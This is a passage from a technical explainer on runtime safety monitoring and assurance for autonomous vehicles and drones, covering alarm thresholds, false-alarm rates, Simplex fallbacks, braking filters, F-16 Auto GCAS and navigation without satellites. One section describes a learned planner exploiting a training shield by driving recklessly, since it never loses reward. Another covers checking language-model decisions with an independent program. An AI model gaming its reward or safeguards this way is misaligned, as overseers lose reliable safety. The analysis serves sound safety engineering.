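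Dario and colleagues tested this idea alongside two other monitors on a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the intended operating conditions. The second checked brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail against the training pictures. The third compared values inside the network with those it had produced when it was right. The network was wrong about 20% of 2,212 simulated pictures. The published results give these rejection rates:

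| Monitor | Network's wrong results rejected | Network's correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Picture unlike training data | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The monitor for unfamiliar pictures was hardly better than rejecting a fifth of the pictures at random. When the researchers added light fog, it rejected 37% of wrong results and 41% of correct ones. In thick fog it rejected nearly everything. It detected fog well, but fog did not reliably indicate that the network was wrong. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such pictures because they are rare in practice, but smoke and fog may be common where the supply vehicle has to work. They deliberately chose a simple method, so a more complex one might do better.

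Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some hazards. Kang and Seo note that familiar terrain may become dangerous, and that unfamiliar terrain may be safe. A grass-covered bog looks just like the fields in the network's training data, while a red tarpaulin on a track may be new to the network but harmless.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past runs. Suppose the supply vehicle has completed 99 successful drives, and engineers have recorded the highest score from each. They want false alarms on at most a fraction ε of successful drives. They sort the N scores from lowest to highest and use score number

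k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean "round up". With N = 99 and ε = 0.05, k is 95. The next successful drive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it causes an alarm only if it takes one of the top five. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies this method to learned robot policies, with a threshold that changes during the run because scores naturally rise and fall as a task proceeds.

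This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. Even a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it. To limit misses, engineers have to calibrate on failures. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* for a monitor that should warn a test pilot a quarter of a second before sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They used 50 simulated unsafe flights for each calibration and tested on 500 more flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit. But with only 50 failures, the formula cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 failures, which is feasible in a simulator but not with real vehicles.

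Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change the probability of any result. Drives on dry ground in June are not exchangeable with a mission in November, and an opponent can deliberately break the assumption. The limit is also only an average over the mixture of conditions, like a failure rate from test missions.

*MOON* (2026) tests a failure monitor for simulated robots that follow natural-language instructions, using calibration runs that differ from the real task. The alarm threshold was set on new paths through familiar scenes, but the monitor was tested in unfamiliar scenes. False alarms occurred in 13.0% of successful runs on one benchmark, instead of the intended 10%, and in 8.0% on another, instead of 7.5%. On the first benchmark, the monitor gave no alarm in 43.7% of failed runs. When alarms did come, the median delay after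 the robot left its route was 13 movement steps on the first benchmark and 21 on the second.

### An alarm for rough ground

A warning's timing matters as much as whether it comes at all. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if a warning comes at any point in the failed run, and reports the time of the warning separately. By that measure, a warning after the supply vehicle's tracks have sunk would count as a detection, even though it would be too late to prevent the failure.

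Kang and Seo tried to give the warning sooner. Previous monitors learned from the moments when a human took over from a robot, but by then the robot may have been in danger for several seconds. So three people watched recordings of such drives and marked the first moment at which continuing along the path would lead into the hazard. Kang and Seo trained a network to use camera images and the robot's planned path and speed to estimate how likely such a moment was within the next four seconds.

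The monitor doesn't react to a single high estimate. Twice a second, it updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − 3)

Here z is how far the estimate is above its usual level at that site, in units of its normal spread. If z is 5 three times in a row, the total rises to 2, 4 and then 6. If z jumps to 8 once and returns to 0, the total rises to 5 and then falls to 2 and 0. With a threshold of 5.5, only the sustained rise causes an alarm.

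The researchers tested the monitor on a small wheeled robot at five new sites with 142 hazardous events. With thresholds set to allow about ten false alarms per hour, it detected 85 events, or 60%. The best of nine other methods, adapted for the comparison, detected 26. The difference was largest where the path looked clear but a sideways slope could tip the robot. When they used the same scores without a running total, the monitor detected only 53 events.

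Of the 85 alarms, 64 came more than two seconds before the human took over. The supply vehicle needs about two seconds to stop from 3 metres per second, including its half-second delay, so by that measure the warning would have been early enough for 45% of the events. The monitor misses hazards hidden from its camera, such as a ditch behind a crest. At three of the sites a person was driving remotely, and the researchers reconstructed the "planned" path from where the robot later went, which would not be possible during a mission. At the two sites where the robot drove itself, the monitor detected 44 of 61 events.

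### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 1 interval in 1,000 contains a failure. A monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals. Over a million intervals, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 intervals with a failure | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 normal intervals | 9,990 | 989,010 |

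Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a failure monitor because normal time steps far outnumber failures, even when researchers create faults on purpose. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), half of the simulated runs included faults or reduced obstacle avoidance, yet 95% of time steps were normal. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 95% accurate.

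Most alarms in the two navigation experiments were real because failures and hazards were common. In *MOON*, 36% of runs on the first benchmark failed, and about 71% of alarms were real. Kang and Seo's robot met a hazard about once every 90 seconds of normal driving, and the published rates imply that about 73% of its alarms were real. If it met a hazard once an hour and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 6% of its alarms would be real.

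Suppose each interval lasts ten seconds. The supply vehicle then raises three to four alarms per trip, but only about one trip in three includes a real alarm. An operator supervising ten vehicles gets an alarm roughly every 90 seconds, and falls behind if each takes two minutes to investigate. After ten false alarms in a row, the operator may dismiss the next one without checking it.

Stopping automatically avoids the problem of operator fatigue, but the vehicle would still halt on the same three or four occasions per trip, usually because of a false alarm. With a five-minute wait each time, the 56-minute trip would take about 74 minutes, and some of the stops might be in view of the enemy. The automatic response to an uncertain alarm should therefore cause little delay or exposure if the alarm is false. Slowing down for a few seconds while the sensors scan again may be better than a full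 stop, though the vehicle must still stop for a person directly ahead.

In this example, reducing false alarms does more to make alarms trustworthy than catching more failures does. If the monitor caught every failure, still only about 9% of alarms would be real. If it instead raised false alarms in only 0.1% of normal intervals, 49% would be real. Engineers could also require two such monitors to agree. If the monitors' mistakes were independent, about 90% of joint alarms would be real, but missed failures would rise from 5% to almost 10%. Rough ground may well cause errors in both monitors at once, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

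Testers also need evidence for the 95% detection rate. By the formula for missions without a failure, the monitor must catch 59 independent failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of failures. If the vehicle fails once in 200 missions, collecting those failures takes about 11,800 missions. Testers can cause failures deliberately by covering a camera or unplugging a receiver, but the result then applies only to the kinds of failure they thought of.

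### Recording the software's decisions

An alarm rarely identifies the fault that caused it. The Department of Defense recommends what it calls cognitive instrumentation, which means recording the software's sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. These records can help testers distinguish a programming mistake from a poor algorithm, missing training data or a broken sensor.

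If the supply vehicle sinks in the meadow, for example, a logged cost of 1 for B3 would indicate an error in the map, while a logged cost of 50 would indicate an error in the planner. Testers can also use these records after a successful trip to find errors that happened to do no harm.

The department warns that the amount of data can be overwhelming. A local map of 62,500 cells, stored ten times a second with four bytes per cell, would take up about 8 GB in one trip. The records may also fail to explain a learned component's behavior. Engineers can save every value inside a neural network and still not know why it mistook a bog for grass.

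### Warning other vehicles

A fault in one vehicle can endanger another that is working properly. Reuters, in a report carried by TRT World, described a US Navy test off California in 2025 in which a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and an earlier one resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The public account does not establish whether the second boat received a warning and failed to act on it, or never received one.

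Suppose two supply vehicles are driving on land, 20 metres apart at 3 metres per second, and the one in front suddenly sinks. Unless the second vehicle's own sensors detect the obstacle, it must receive a warning within about five seconds to stop in time. If the warning goes only to an operator, who must read it and send a command, five seconds may not be enough.

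## Handing control to a simpler trusted system

An alarm protects a vehicle only if something acts on it in time. In runtime assurance, a monitor can override the main software and hand control to a trusted fallback without waiting for an operator. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this approach is becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems. The fallback may only have to stop the vehicle, so it can be small enough for engineers to prove how it behaves.

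### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described this division in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). He illustrates it with a program that sorts a list. A fast, complicated sorting method may contain mistakes, while bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The program runs the fast method and checks the result. If the result is wrong, it sorts the list again with bubble sort, so the final list is always correct and sorting is usually fast.

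A computer cannot check a steering command in the same way, because whether "turn left 5 degrees" is right depends on what happens next. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore tracks the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. The main controller drives as long as the fallback could still rescue the vehicle. A monitor checks this continuously, and a switching rule hands control to the fallback just before a rescue would become impossible. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the fallback while gaining the features of the main controller.

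The fallback controller uses well-understood classical methods and runs on a minimal operating system. Its designers give up performance so that it can keep the vehicle under control from as many states as possible. For the supply vehicle, it might only hold the current heading and brake.

The monitor has to switch while the vehicle is still in the safe set, which contains the states where the vehicle is not breaking a safety rule and can avoid breaking one from then on. This set is smaller than the set of states where the vehicle is merely not breaking a rule at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is already outside the safe set because no driver could stop it in time.

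Engineers can sometimes work out the safe set in advance and store it as a formula. For a complicated vehicle, this may be impossible or may give a set so small that the fallback takes over far too often. The monitor can instead simulate where the vehicle would go if the fallback took over now, and check that the path is clear and ends in a state where the vehicle can safely remain. This method copes well with changing surroundings, but its predictions get less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. It also checks the path only at separate moments, so it could miss a thin post that the vehicle would hit between two checks.

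A ground vehicle can end the manoeuvre by stopping, but a fast fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving and may need a circle 2 km across. If the aircraft flies below the ridges into a valley 1.5 km wide and cannot climb out, it leaves the safe set as it enters the valley, even though the nearest slope may be 700 m away.

The designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the vehicle is safe again, from latched ones, which wait for a stated release condition. With an unlatched system, the supply vehicle might jerk towards a wall as the main software repeatedly accelerates and the fallback brakes. A latched system might keep the vehicle stopped until the way has been clear for ten seconds, which is smoother but slower.

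### A braking check

The simplest switching rule compares the distance to an obstacle with the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. Take a faster version of the supply vehicle that drives at 10 metres per second with a delay of half a second:

| Ground | Deceleration | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Total |
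|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4 m/s² | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| Mud | 2 m/s² | 5 m | 25 m | 30 m |

Suppose the monitor is set for dry ground, and a fallen tree lies across a muddy track. The monitor lets the main software drive on until the tree is 17.5 m away, then hands control to the fallback, which brakes. The vehicle covers 5 m before the brakes take effect, leaving 12.5 m, and hits the tree at √(10² − 2 × 2 × 12.5), or about 7 metres per second. The monitor calculated correctly and the fallback braked as hard as it could, but the vehicle was already outside its true safe set when the fallback took over.

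The monitor could always assume mud, but this would reduce the speed it allows on dry ground by about a quarter. If the sensors detect a fallen tree from 20 m away, the vehicle can stop in time from at most 8 metres per second under the mud assumption, compared with 10.8 under the dry-ground assumption. The software could instead estimate grip from how the tracks respond, but this measures grip under the vehicle, which may differ from grip on the ground ahead, where the vehicle will brake.

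The rule also needs a margin for the time between checks. If the monitor runs twice a second, the vehicle can travel up to 5 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the simpler system 5 m earlier than the table implies.

### Correcting a command instead of taking over

A safety filter is less abrupt than a full handover. It passes the main software's safe commands through unaltered and changes unsafe ones only as much as needed to keep the vehicle safe. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the benefit as isolating the unverified parts of the system behind a filter that engineers have high confidence in.

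Let h be a number calculated from the vehicle's state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. If the main software asks for the command u_des, the filter finds the command u that

minimises (u − u_des)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all when h = 0. A vehicle that starts in a safe state and obeys the condition therefore stays in one.

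For a vehicle driving at a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. If the delay is left out to keep the algebra short,

h = d − v²/2a

The command u is the acceleration. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With a speed of 10 metres per second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and α set to 0.5 per second, the filter's limits are:

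| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 40 m | 4 m/s² |
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² (half braking) |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

If the main software commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared at 52.5 m, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 32.5 m, it reduces the same command to zero. The vehicle slows progressively. Full braking always satisfies the condition as long as h is not negative, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. A larger α would let the main software drive closer before the filter intervened, but the vehicle would then brake harder.

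That guarantee also depends on the assumed deceleration. If the filter assumes 4 metres per second squared and the mud allows only 2, then at h = 0 it commands full braking but h still falls at 5 metres per second. As with the braking check, engineers can restore the guarantee by assuming the lowest deceleration, but the vehicle must then travel more slowly.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best-known system of this kind in service, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots and has flown on operational F-16s since late 2014. The main controller is the pilot, who cannot be verified. Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain profile. According to Edwards Air Force Base, when the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity)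 until the aircraft is clear.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system is designed to act at the last moment because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that operates its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary. The pilot can also override it.

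Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by one of the developers, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an earlier count. Before the system existed, the Air Force had 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 in which a working F-16 was flown into the ground, with 24 deaths, according to an article on DefenceTalk. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such deaths.

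The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, because without it most of those aircraft would probably have crashed. But they do not establish the 98% figure, because a list of saves leaves out any occasion on which the system should have acted and failed. Even if there were no such failures, 12 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 22%, and confirming a 98% success rate would take 149 successes in a row. The claim therefore has to rest mainly on flight tests and analysis of past crashes. People also disagree about what counts as a save. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves of F-22 fighters, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them.

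Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor on the supply vehicle would have, because it guards against only one hazard, hitting terrain, which doesn't move. The system uses GPS to locate the aircraft in a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. No such database lists the ditches, fallen trees and people on a 10 km supply route.

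An F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows how much depends on the sensor. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. It had an older function that only warns the pilot and that measured height with a radar altimeter on the belly. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and failed to recover. In a steep dive or a steep bank, the altimeter no longer points at the ground. The aircraft was outside the altimeter's working limits throughout the final dive, so the function would have given no warning.

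The board's reconstruction shows the problem from the mud example in a real case. At one point the aircraft was 7,500 feet above sea level, diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots. An immediate 7 g pull with the engine at idle and the speedbrakes open would have ended the dive within about 2,000 feet. A 4 g pull, the most the pilot seems to have made, would have needed 3,500 to 4,000 feet. If a monitor had assumed a 7 g pull but the fallback could deliver only 4 g, the monitor would have handed over control too late.

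### When the main controller is learned

The US Air Force's X-62A is a two-seat F-16 rebuilt so that experimental software can fly it. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft could disengage the experimental software when set limits were exceeded. Safety pilots on board could also take over at any time, but did not need to during the dogfights.

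These flights show that a machine-learned pilot can manoeuvre hard close to another aircraft without crashing. They are weaker evidence about automatic fallbacks, because the last layer of protection was a trained human who could recognise trouble that no engineer had written a rule for. The XQ-58A and the newer Collaborative Combat Aircraft have no one on board, so only software can provide that layer.

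Engineers can also use a filter during training, often called a shield, to keep a real robot from wrecking itself while it learns by trial and error. But the network may learn to rely on the shield. Suppose the supply vehicle's motion planner trains with a shield that always brakes in time. Driving at full speed towards a wall then never causes a collision, so the network loses no reward for it and gains a little for the time saved. The planner may finish training without a collision and then drive into a wall once the shield is removed.

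How often the main software needs the shield matters even if the shield stays on in service. Suppose the shield fails on one intervention in 1,000. If the software needs it once in 100 missions, there will be about one accident in 100,000 missions. If the software needs it ten times per mission, there will be about one in 100. An accident record compiled with the shield on could look excellent in both cases until the vehicle had completed a great many missions.

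Testers can measure how much a trained network depends on the filter by running it in simulation with the filter switched off, counting the collisions, and comparing the total with the count for a network trained without a filter. They should also report how often the filter intervenes, even when every mission ends well. If the network depends on the filter, engineers can retrain it with a penalty for each intervention, so that it learns to keep away from the boundary. Too large a penalty may make the vehicle avoid narrow gaps it could safely drive through.

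### Checking decisions made by language models

A braking check cannot detect a decision that is physically safe but pointless. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for drones that search for missing people. When a drone photographs an object such as a dropped mitten, a vision-language model (which takes in both pictures and text) describes it. A language model then assesses whether the object belongs to the missing person, proposes areas to search next, and determines whether the drone should act at once or an operator should look first. A mistake in this process could send the drone to the wrong side of a river, even if the flight itself is safe.

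A "cognition envelope" independently checks the proposal before the drone carries it out. Here a conventional program calculates how likely the lost person is to be in each area. It uses the location of the last sighting, the time since then, walking speeds on different ground, and the tendency of lost people to follow features such as trails and shorelines. A second program estimates how much time and battery power the flight would use.

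The first program measures each proposed area's rank among all the areas and the ratio of its score to the best area's score. Both measures are necessary. If the best of 100 areas scores 0.6 and the second best scores 0.02, the second ranks very high but is hardly worth a flight. The program accepts proposals that do well on both measures, sends borderline ones to a human and rejects the rest. It relaxes its thresholds when the probabilities are spread evenly over the map, because no area then stands out.

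The researchers tested the idea on ten written search scenarios, half of them based on reports of real searches, and flew no drones. They varied the clues, the weather and the time since the last sighting. Before the program took the new clue into account, it judged the proposals as follows:

| Position of the clue | Checks | Accepted | Sent to a human | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the likely search area | 240 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
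| Farther away | 120 | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The check was stricter with less plausible proposals, as intended. But the table does not show how often its decisions were correct, because the evaluation did not establish which proposals would have found the person. Rejecting a clue far from the expected area could be a serious mistake, since it may be the most valuable one in the search.

When the researchers let the program update its map with the clue, it accepted more proposals in both groups. That makes sense if the mitten belongs to the child, but the language model that judges whether it does is the same one whose proposal the program is checking. If the model is wrong about the mitten, the map shifts towards the wrong place and the program then accepts the model's proposal. The model correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant clues in the tests, but ten clues are only enough to rule out error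 rates above about 26%. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues list shared evidence and possible flaws in the checking program as unsolved problems.

The check is also slow. The language models took about 12 seconds per clue, and the probability program took between 3 seconds and a minute, depending on the region's size. That delay is acceptable in a search, but a vehicle at 10 metres per second covers 120 metres in 12 seconds. A check on a journey's purpose therefore has to run alongside a fast collision check and cannot replace it.

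### How much still has to be trusted

The central claim for runtime assurance is that only the small trusted part needs full verification. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a more complex main controller does not make safety harder to verify, and that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification. If they are right, an army's developers could retrain the motion planner every month without restarting the count of test missions.

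Even a partly trusted fallback can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose an army wants to show that a vehicle will collide with something in no more than 1 in 10,000 missions. Direct testing would take about 30,000 missions without a collision. Testers could instead use 299 missions to show that the main software needs the fallback in fewer than 1 in 100, and 299 staged emergencies to show that the fallback fails in fewer than 1 in 100. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000.

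But suppose that one emergency in ten happens on mud, where the monitor always brakes too late, and that the testers staged all 299 emergencies on dry ground. The vehicle would pass both tests and could still collide on one mission in 1,000. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. According to a summary of Sha's paper, the high-performance side should also meet the same rigorous standard.

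The claim first requires engineers to define a boundary. They can do this for tipping over, using slope, speed and turning rate, or for hitting a wall. The grass-covered bog is harder because no formula relates what the sensors measure at the edge of the meadow to how far the tracks will sink in the middle. A filter that checks only for walls and slopes would let the vehicle drive into the bog.

The monitor also needs reliable sensors, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet for ground vehicles. If the monitor and the motion planner get obstacle distances from the same neural network, both will miss any person the network misses. The network is then part of the trusted system, and engineers have to verify it after all. They could instead give the monitor its own lidar and have it stop the vehicle for any solid echo within the stopping distance, a rule simple enough to verify. But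 tall grass in the meadow also returns echoes, so the vehicle would halt every few metres. To tell a person from grass, the monitor would probably need a learned component of its own.

The fallback system must also be able to reach a safe state. Stopping on a bare ridge in combat is not safe, even if a proof shows that the fallback always stops the vehicle in time.

Finally, the fallback has to be correct. The conventional layer can also cause a crash, although people tend to assume it is safer than the learned layer. A YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new uncrewed jets, crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026 and was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the accident to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot handles the basics of flying and is separate from the mission software that other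 firms were developing.

Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the YFQ-42's new autopilot, designed for hard manoeuvres, had only about 43 flights behind it, while General Atomics' standard autopilot for its slower drones had 9.3 million flight hours. Even 43 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6.7% per flight. The new autopilot also protected the aircraft by limiting its commands, and these limits changed with speed. The company's president said that this scaling "gets really complicated".

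Autopilots of this general type use a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that will produce a desired motion. If the model's weight for the aircraft is 10% too low, the autopilot will command about 10% too little lift to hold it level. If the model's centre of gravity is wrong, a given movement of the control surfaces will raise or lower the nose by a different amount than the autopilot calculated. The public accounts do not give the size of the YFQ-42A's error or the sequence of events that followed.

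Those accounts do not mention runtime assurance either, so the crash is not a case of a fallback failing. It does show the danger of using such an autopilot as the fallback. A monitor that detected a dangerous command from the mission software would hand control to a program that was about to crash the aircraft. If the monitor used the same wrong weight to calculate its safe set, it would also report that the fallback could fly the aircraft safely.

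*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes a version of Simplex that replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. For example, the vehicle might carry out a new command only after finding a stopping manoeuvre that would still work afterwards. If it found none, it would use the last manoeuvre that passed the check. A mistake in the program that generates these manoeuvres would do less harm, because the check would reject a bad one. But the check still needs a correct model of the vehicle, because it would otherwise pass a manoeuvre calculated for the wrong weight, or for two working tracks when one has just come off.

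## Operating without satellite navigation, clear sensors or a radio link

A fallback that brakes for obstacles needs a sensor that can detect them, and one that takes the vehicle home needs the vehicle's position. The vehicle can lose either on an ordinary trip. Degraded conditions include any loss or worsening of sensors, navigation signals, communications or the vehicle itself, whatever the cause. For example, a satellite receiver may give no position under wet trees, beside a cliff, after a cable breaks or when an enemy jams its signal. The vehicle has the same problem each time, so engineers can test its response to the loss without knowing every cause. They still need to know the causes to estimate how often losses happen, how long they last and which ones happen together.

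### How a position estimate drifts

Jamming drowns out a navigation satellite's signal with a stronger one, so the receiver gives no position. Spoofing instead makes it give a false position. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and radio power falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer 20 km away transmits with the same power as a satellite, its signal arrives about a million times stronger.

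Without satellite fixes, the software has to add up the vehicle's movements from its last known position, and any error in direction carries it steadily sideways:

sideways error = distance × sin(heading error)

After 10 km with a heading error of 1°, the supply vehicle is about 175 m from where its software places it. The cells on the meadow map are 100 m wide, so the position error exceeds one cell after 5.7 km. The vehicle could then drive into a bog even if the map shows the bog's location correctly.

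An inertial unit has a further problem. It measures acceleration, and the software adds this up once to get speed and again to get distance. If the accelerometer always reads too high by an amount b, the position error after time t is

error = ½bt²

A gyroscope, which measures rotation, can cause larger errors. If it drifts, the software's estimate of which way is level gradually tilts, and the software counts part of gravity as forward acceleration. The resulting position error grows with the cube of time, as gωt³/6, where g is the acceleration of gravity and ω is the drift rate.

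| Time without a fix | Accelerometer bias of 0.001 g | Gyroscope drift of 10° per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 17 km |

The accelerometer formula overstates the error on long trips. As the estimated position moves, the software adjusts its calculated direction of "down" to follow the Earth's curve, and the resulting gravity correction pulls the estimate back. The error therefore rises and falls in a cycle of about 84 minutes instead of growing indefinitely. With a bias of 0.001 g, it peaks at about 13 km after 42 minutes, where the formula gives 31 km, but either error is too large for navigating a 10 km trip.

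A ground vehicle can limit inertial drift simply by stopping, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do in flight. While the vehicle is stationary, any speed its inertial unit reports must be an error. A bias of 0.001 g produces a false speed of 0.59 metres per second after one minute. If the vehicle stops every minute and the software resets the speed to zero, the position error after ten minutes of driving is about 180 m instead of 1.8 km. The software can also calculate the bias from the false speed and subtract it from later readings.

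Counting track rotations also helps, because the position error then grows with distance rather than with the square of time. But if the tracks slip by 5% on wet clay, the vehicle has travelled only 9.5 km when its software calculates 10 km.

### Finding a position without satellites

Visual-inertial odometry uses a camera and an inertial unit to estimate how a vehicle has moved. The software picks out distinct points in each picture, such as the corner of a stone, and finds them again in the next. It calculates the camera's movement from how these points shift, and uses the inertial unit to track movement between pictures. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would put the supply vehicle 100 m off at the end of its 10 km trip.

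The method needs points that the software can find again. Darkness hides them, and fresh snow or a bare field may offer very few. Tall grass has plenty, but the wind moves them. Aligning lidar scans, as the Warthog research robot does, works in the dark but needs distinctive shapes. On a flat, open field, each scan looks much like the last. Between two straight hedges, the scans show how far the vehicle is from each side but not how far along it has driven.

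These methods only slow the drift. To remove it, the vehicle has to recognise something whose location it knows. In terrain matching, an aircraft measures the height of the ground along its path and looks for the same pattern in a stored map. Suppose the map has these heights in metres, 100 m apart:

- Hills: 40, 42, 47, 55, 52, 44, 41
- Flat field: 40, 41, 40, 40, 40, 41, 40

The aircraft takes three measurements starting at the third point, with errors of +1, −1 and +1 m. Over the hills it measures 48, 54 and 53 m, and over the field 41, 39 and 41 m. For each possible starting point, the software adds up the squared differences between the map and the measurements, and the point with the lowest total is the best match.

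| Assumed starting point | Total over hills | Total over flat field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 6 |
| 2 | 89 | 2 |
| 3 (correct) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 134 | 2 |
| 5 | 260 | 6 |

The same measurement errors are harmless over the hills but lead to a wrong answer over the field. A longer series of measurements would help, provided the field has some slope or bump.

Image matching compares a picture taken from the air with stored satellite pictures. It works over flat ground if there are roads, field boundaries or buildings. Snow can cover the boundaries, and ordinary cameras do not work in the dark. Shelling can destroy the landmarks, so a satellite picture from before the fighting may show a village and two rows of trees where there is now rubble and bare earth. Shelling should affect terrain matching less, because a crater changes the height of the ground by only a few metres and the hills remain.

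A wrong match can do more harm than no match, and it is hard to reject when the position estimate is already poor. The innovation test compares the distance between each new position and the estimated one with the error the software expects. If the expected spread has grown to 500 m after a long gap, a match 800 m away gives q = (800/500)² = 2.56, well below the 1% limit of 9.21 for a two-coordinate position, so the software accepts it. Engineers therefore need to test a substitute for satellite navigation after a long period without fixes.

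### Smoke, dust, rain and grass

Smoke weakens light by the same fraction over every metre. Let visibility V be the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. The contrast left in a camera picture at distance R is then about e^(−3R/V). A laser pulse has to travel to the object and back, so the share of its light that survives the smoke is about e^(−6R/V). This assumes that the smoke affects laser light and visible light equally, though fine smoke often weakens infrared lasers less. With a visibility of 30 m, the formulas give:

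| Distance to object | Camera contrast left | Lidar light left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m (stopping distance at 3 m/s) | 67% | 45% |
| 17.5 m (stopping distance at 10 m/s, dry ground) | 17% | 3% |
| 30 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The slow supply vehicle may still detect an obstacle in time, but the faster version may not. If the smoke thickens until visibility is 10 m, the lidar keeps about 9% of its light at 4 m and almost none at 17.5 m. Real smoke also drifts in clumps, so a sensor may work for ten seconds and then fail for three.

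Dust also causes the opposite error, because particles close to the vehicle reflect laser light and the mapping software may record them as a solid object. A vehicle following another along a dry track could stop for the dust. Its engineers might filter out such echoes, but the filter could also remove the echoes from a thin post. Raindrops on a camera lens can blur the same part of every picture until something wipes them off. Tall grass hides objects behind it from both cameras and lidar.

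Learned components can also fail on images that a person could still use. The experimental taxiing network, for example, misread most dark images. Engineers therefore cannot rely on the sensor maker's stated range alone and have to measure the output of the whole perception system in poor conditions.

Radar works much better in smoke and dust. Vehicle radars commonly use a wavelength of about 4 mm, far larger than most of the particles. Heavy rain weakens such a signal by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, so an echo from 50 m away loses only about a fifth of its power. However, radar captures less detail. At a distance of 17.5 m, a radar with an angular resolution of 2° will merge two objects less than 60 cm apart. It may detect a car through smoke but fail to distinguish a person from the bush beside them.

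### Three sensors with one weakness

Designers often add sensors so that one can fail safely. If each of three sensors fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

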